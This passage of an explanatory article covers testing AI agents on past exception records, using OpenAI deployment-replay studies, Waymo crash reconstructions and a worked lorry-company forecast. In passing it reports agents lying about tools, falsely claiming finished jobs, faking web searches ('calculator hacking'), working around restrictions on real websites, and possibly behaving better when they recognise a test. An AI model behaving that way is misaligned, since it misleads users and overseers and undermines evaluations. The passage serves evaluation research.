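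This gives designers who work from exception records a reason to check the test environment before blaming the age of the cases. In the lorry case, a phone that always connects at once could distort the results more than using a record from last spring. But the conversations in OpenAI's forecasts were only weeks or months old, so the study provides little evidence about records from five years ago.

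Rates can drift even over a few weeks. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may have come from OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from a long period for breadth, but concluded that the most recent ones might have been better.

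Sheahan and Carroll also tried much older material, WildChat, the public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a smaller loss of accuracy than one might expect from chats two or three years old, but the errors varied widely between tasks. They were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll identified as most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a job, than for the rest.

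Age is only one possible reason, since few of the public chats involved long tasks with tools.

The public chats predicted how the models would rank in real use somewhat better than they predicted rates of misbehaviour. For each kind of misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models twice, once by how often they misbehaved in the public chats and once by how often they did so in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. An evaluator with old cases can therefore have some confidence about which of two agents is better, but less about how often either will fail.

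### Can the agent tell that it is a test?

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work, which would make any forecast based on the test unreliable. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. It classified 5.12% of the replayed conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as tests. For conventional tests, including SWE-bench, the rate was 98.9% to 100%.

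The conventional tests were recognizable as tests mostly by their format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests, users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

Cases from work records start with the same advantage, because real people wrote them for real reasons. A designer can easily lose it by tidying up an angry complaint or having a simulated carrier answer every call in complete sentences. They can run the same check by mixing logs from the test with logs from real work and asking a model to tell them apart. A newer model may notice more than GPT-5.2 did, so the designer needs to repeat the check with each new agent.

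### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

Self-driving cars offer a precedent for putting a machine in situations that people once faced. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes, mostly from police reports. The crashes happened from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. The researchers then simulated what would have happened if Waymo's software had replaced one of the drivers. They used the version Waymo had on the road when it published the results in 2021.

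In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had started the trouble, for example by running a red light, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to react. It avoided the crash in 82% of these, made it less severe in 10%, and changed nothing in 8%. In all of those unchanged cases, another car hit the car the software was driving from behind.

The perfect score in the first group is partly due to the choice of cases. If a crash happened because a driver ran a red light, any car that stops at red lights will avoid it. Because every case in the set was one in which people had failed, the set could not show whether the software would cause crashes in situations that people handle safely. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the company also left out crashes in conditions that its cars did not yet drive in.

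Waymo's cars have since driven much further, reaching 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The table gives its figures for three types of crash in which anyone was injured.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
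|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 72 | 2 |

These are the company's own figures, and the expected numbers include an estimate of human crashes that nobody reported to the police. An independent study of about 50 million miles also found that Waymo crashed less often, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

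Besides the general direction, the reconstructions correctly predicted which type of crash would fall least. Being hit from behind was the only situation in which the simulated car could do nothing, and rear-end crashes have fallen least on the road. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a similar pattern across all companies that report driverless crashes in the United States. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles ran into the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

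This is the best example here of old cases predicting later performance, but the link between the two is loose. Waymo has changed its software since 2021 and now operates in more cities, and most injury crashes are not fatal. Traffic also suits this kind of prediction, because braking distances and the meaning of a red light stay the same from year to year, while a haulier's carriers, customers and policies change.

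### When somebody repairs the cause

Organisations investigate incidents partly to stop them from happening again. Once Priya's company has an alert for certificates close to expiry, it matters less whether an agent can trace failed payments to an expired certificate. If every organisation learned this well from its incidents, its records would describe only problems that no longer occur.

Many exceptions recur because their causes remain. Chen and colleagues attribute repeated incidents at Microsoft to first responses that didn't fix the cause, unresolved weaknesses, and outside services that kept failing. *Breaking the Cycle of Recurring Failures* (2024) describes older banking systems in which staff log and categorise incidents without properly investigating them, because each team looks after only its own part. In its examples, storage ran out three times and backups failed twice. Because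 the paper is about recurring failures, its examples don't show how common they are, and failures may recur less often in better-run systems.

A company also cannot prevent the causes of some exceptions, but it can change its policy to cover them. If a parcel reaches a customer late because a neighbour was on holiday, for example, the shop can start the 30-day refund period when the customer actually gets the parcel. The late refund would then be an ordinary one, and an agent that still asked a supervisor about it would be wasting her time. The designer can keep such a case in the evaluation but has to replace the policy and the reference answer.

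A repair can also make old records misleading. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* acknowledges that when a cause becomes outdated, its system cannot determine that it should prefer the newer incident. An agent that has learned from old tickets could likewise keep attributing incidents to a fault that engineers fixed long ago. A test made only of old cases would reward this error, so the test also needs some recent incidents with the same symptom but a different cause.

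### Old faults in new combinations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Hollnagel goes further and argues that accidents can arise when ordinary variations in several people's work coincide, even if nothing has failed. If they are right, the worst future exceptions will not resemble any single past one.

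A company that knows 40 kinds of exception has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three. Even if it has handled all 40 kinds many times, its records will contain very few of these combinations.

Most exceptions in a dispatcher's notes are ordinary problems, such as late lorries and locked gates, rather than the interacting failures Perrow describes. Evidence from cloud services suggests that many of these ordinary problems recur. To test agents on combinations of failures, a designer can join recorded cases. SREGym's overloaded hotel-booking application shows how difficult such combinations can be for agents.

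Such tests don't give a failure rate, though, and replaying past cases has a limit even for single events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts this limit at behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. To test for rare disasters, evaluators have to construct the situation themselves.

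### Exceptions that agents bring with them

Human records show what goes wrong when people do the work, but an agent may fail in other ways. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. A designer is also unlikely to learn about calculator hacking from a clerk's tickets, because it involves pretending to search the web while doing arithmetic, which a clerk has no reason to do.

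Replaying old cases can reveal new failures if somebody looks for them. Williams and colleagues ran an automated search for unfamiliar misbehaviour on replayed conversations and found that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. A grader that checks only for dispatchers' mistakes would miss such behaviour, so an evaluator should also read a sample of logs without a checklist, including logs from cases the agent passed.

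An agent can also change which cases arise. In Waymo's figures, rear-end collisions make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, but roughly half of those its cars had. The cars avoid most other crashes but still get hit from behind. Similarly, an agent that settles all simple refunds would leave human staff with a harder mix of cases than their old records contain. More customers may also invent stories about a neighbour if they learn that the shop's agent believes any such story.

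Records from before the agent arrived cannot contain these cases, so the company can find them only by letting the agent do some of the work under supervision and recording what happens. It should label these records as the agent's, because they show what goes wrong with this agent and may not apply to the next one.

### Checking a test set against later cases

A company can find out how well its past exceptions predict future ones by making a forecast and comparing it with what happens. Waymo did something similar before it removed the test drivers from its cars. It had built more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, mainly from driving data. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), it then reviewed road-test events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have crashed, to confirm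 that the scenarios covered the difficulties the cars were meeting.

Suppose the lorry company does this with its exceptions. On 30 June it stops adding records to the test set and fixes the version of the agent and the grading rules. It sorts the exceptions from January to June into four kinds and tests the agent on each. Its forecast is the pass rate for each kind, weighted by how common the kind was:

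0.4 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 78%.

The company writes this number down before it looks at any later case. From July to September it picks 100 new exceptions at random, turns them into test cases by the same method, and runs the same agent on them.

| Kind of exception | Share, January–June | Pass rate, old cases | New cases, July–September | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown with a chilled load | 40% | 90% | 30 | 27 |
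| Lorry turned away at a depot | 30% | 70% | 40 | 24 |
| Wrong paperwork | 20% | 80% | 20 | 16 |
| Booking system down | 10% | 50% | 0 | – |
| Older lorry banned from a city centre | 0% | – | 10 | 2 |
| All | 100% | 78% (forecast) | 100 | 69 |

The agent passed 69 cases instead of 78. To see why, the company applies the old pass rates to the 90 new cases of familiar kinds. That gives 27 + 28 + 16 = 71 passes, or 79%, almost the same as the forecast. The changed proportions of familiar kinds therefore made hardly any difference.

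The agent passed 67 of those 90 cases, four fewer than forecast. The whole shortfall is in the cases of lorries turned away at depots, where it passed 24 of 40 instead of 28, a difference that can easily be chance. The ban on older lorries matters more, and the company can look into it first. At the forecast rate, the agent would have passed about eight of these ten cases. It passed two, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

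It can also check the test environment, as Williams and colleagues did with their replays. Suppose the agent had handled the same 100 exceptions at work, with a dispatcher ready to step in, and had succeeded in 64 by the same grading rules. Of the 14 points between the forecast and the actual result, nine would come from changes in the cases and five from differences between the test and the job, perhaps because real carriers put the agent on hold.

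Next, the company removes outdated cases from the forecast. It replaced its booking system in July, and none of the 100 new exceptions involved the system going down. If outages still made up 10% of exceptions, a sample of 100 would almost certainly have included some. The company therefore moves the outage cases to a separate file, which it keeps in case the new system has the same weakness.

The company should not retire a kind of case just because three months went by without one. A kind that makes up 1% of exceptions has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. Some kinds are also seasonal, so a summer sample won't include lorries stuck in snow. The company should retire a kind when it knows what change stopped those cases from occurring, or when the kind has been absent for at least a full year (longer for severe cases) and nobody who does the work expects it back.

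The new cases then join the set, but they stop being a fair test once the developers have used them to improve the agent. Waymo faced this problem when it simulated what its cars would have done if test drivers had not taken over in 2019. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that the company used the software from the time of each event, because developers had already used those events to improve the latest version and its results could have been misleading. For the same reason, the lorry company has to test its improved agent on exceptions from October onwards.

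The company should also compare each forecast with the simplest alternative. If it keeps the same agent and little else changes, the best guess for the autumn may be that the agent will succeed 64% of the time again. OpenAI's results suggest that a more elaborate forecast may not be more accurate. The test set is more useful when the company considers a different agent, which has no record at work. If the new agent passes 80% of the updated set, the company might subtract the five points by which the test overstated the old agent's success rate and predict 75%. This assumes that the test overstates both agents' success rates equally, which the company can check after the new agent's first three months.
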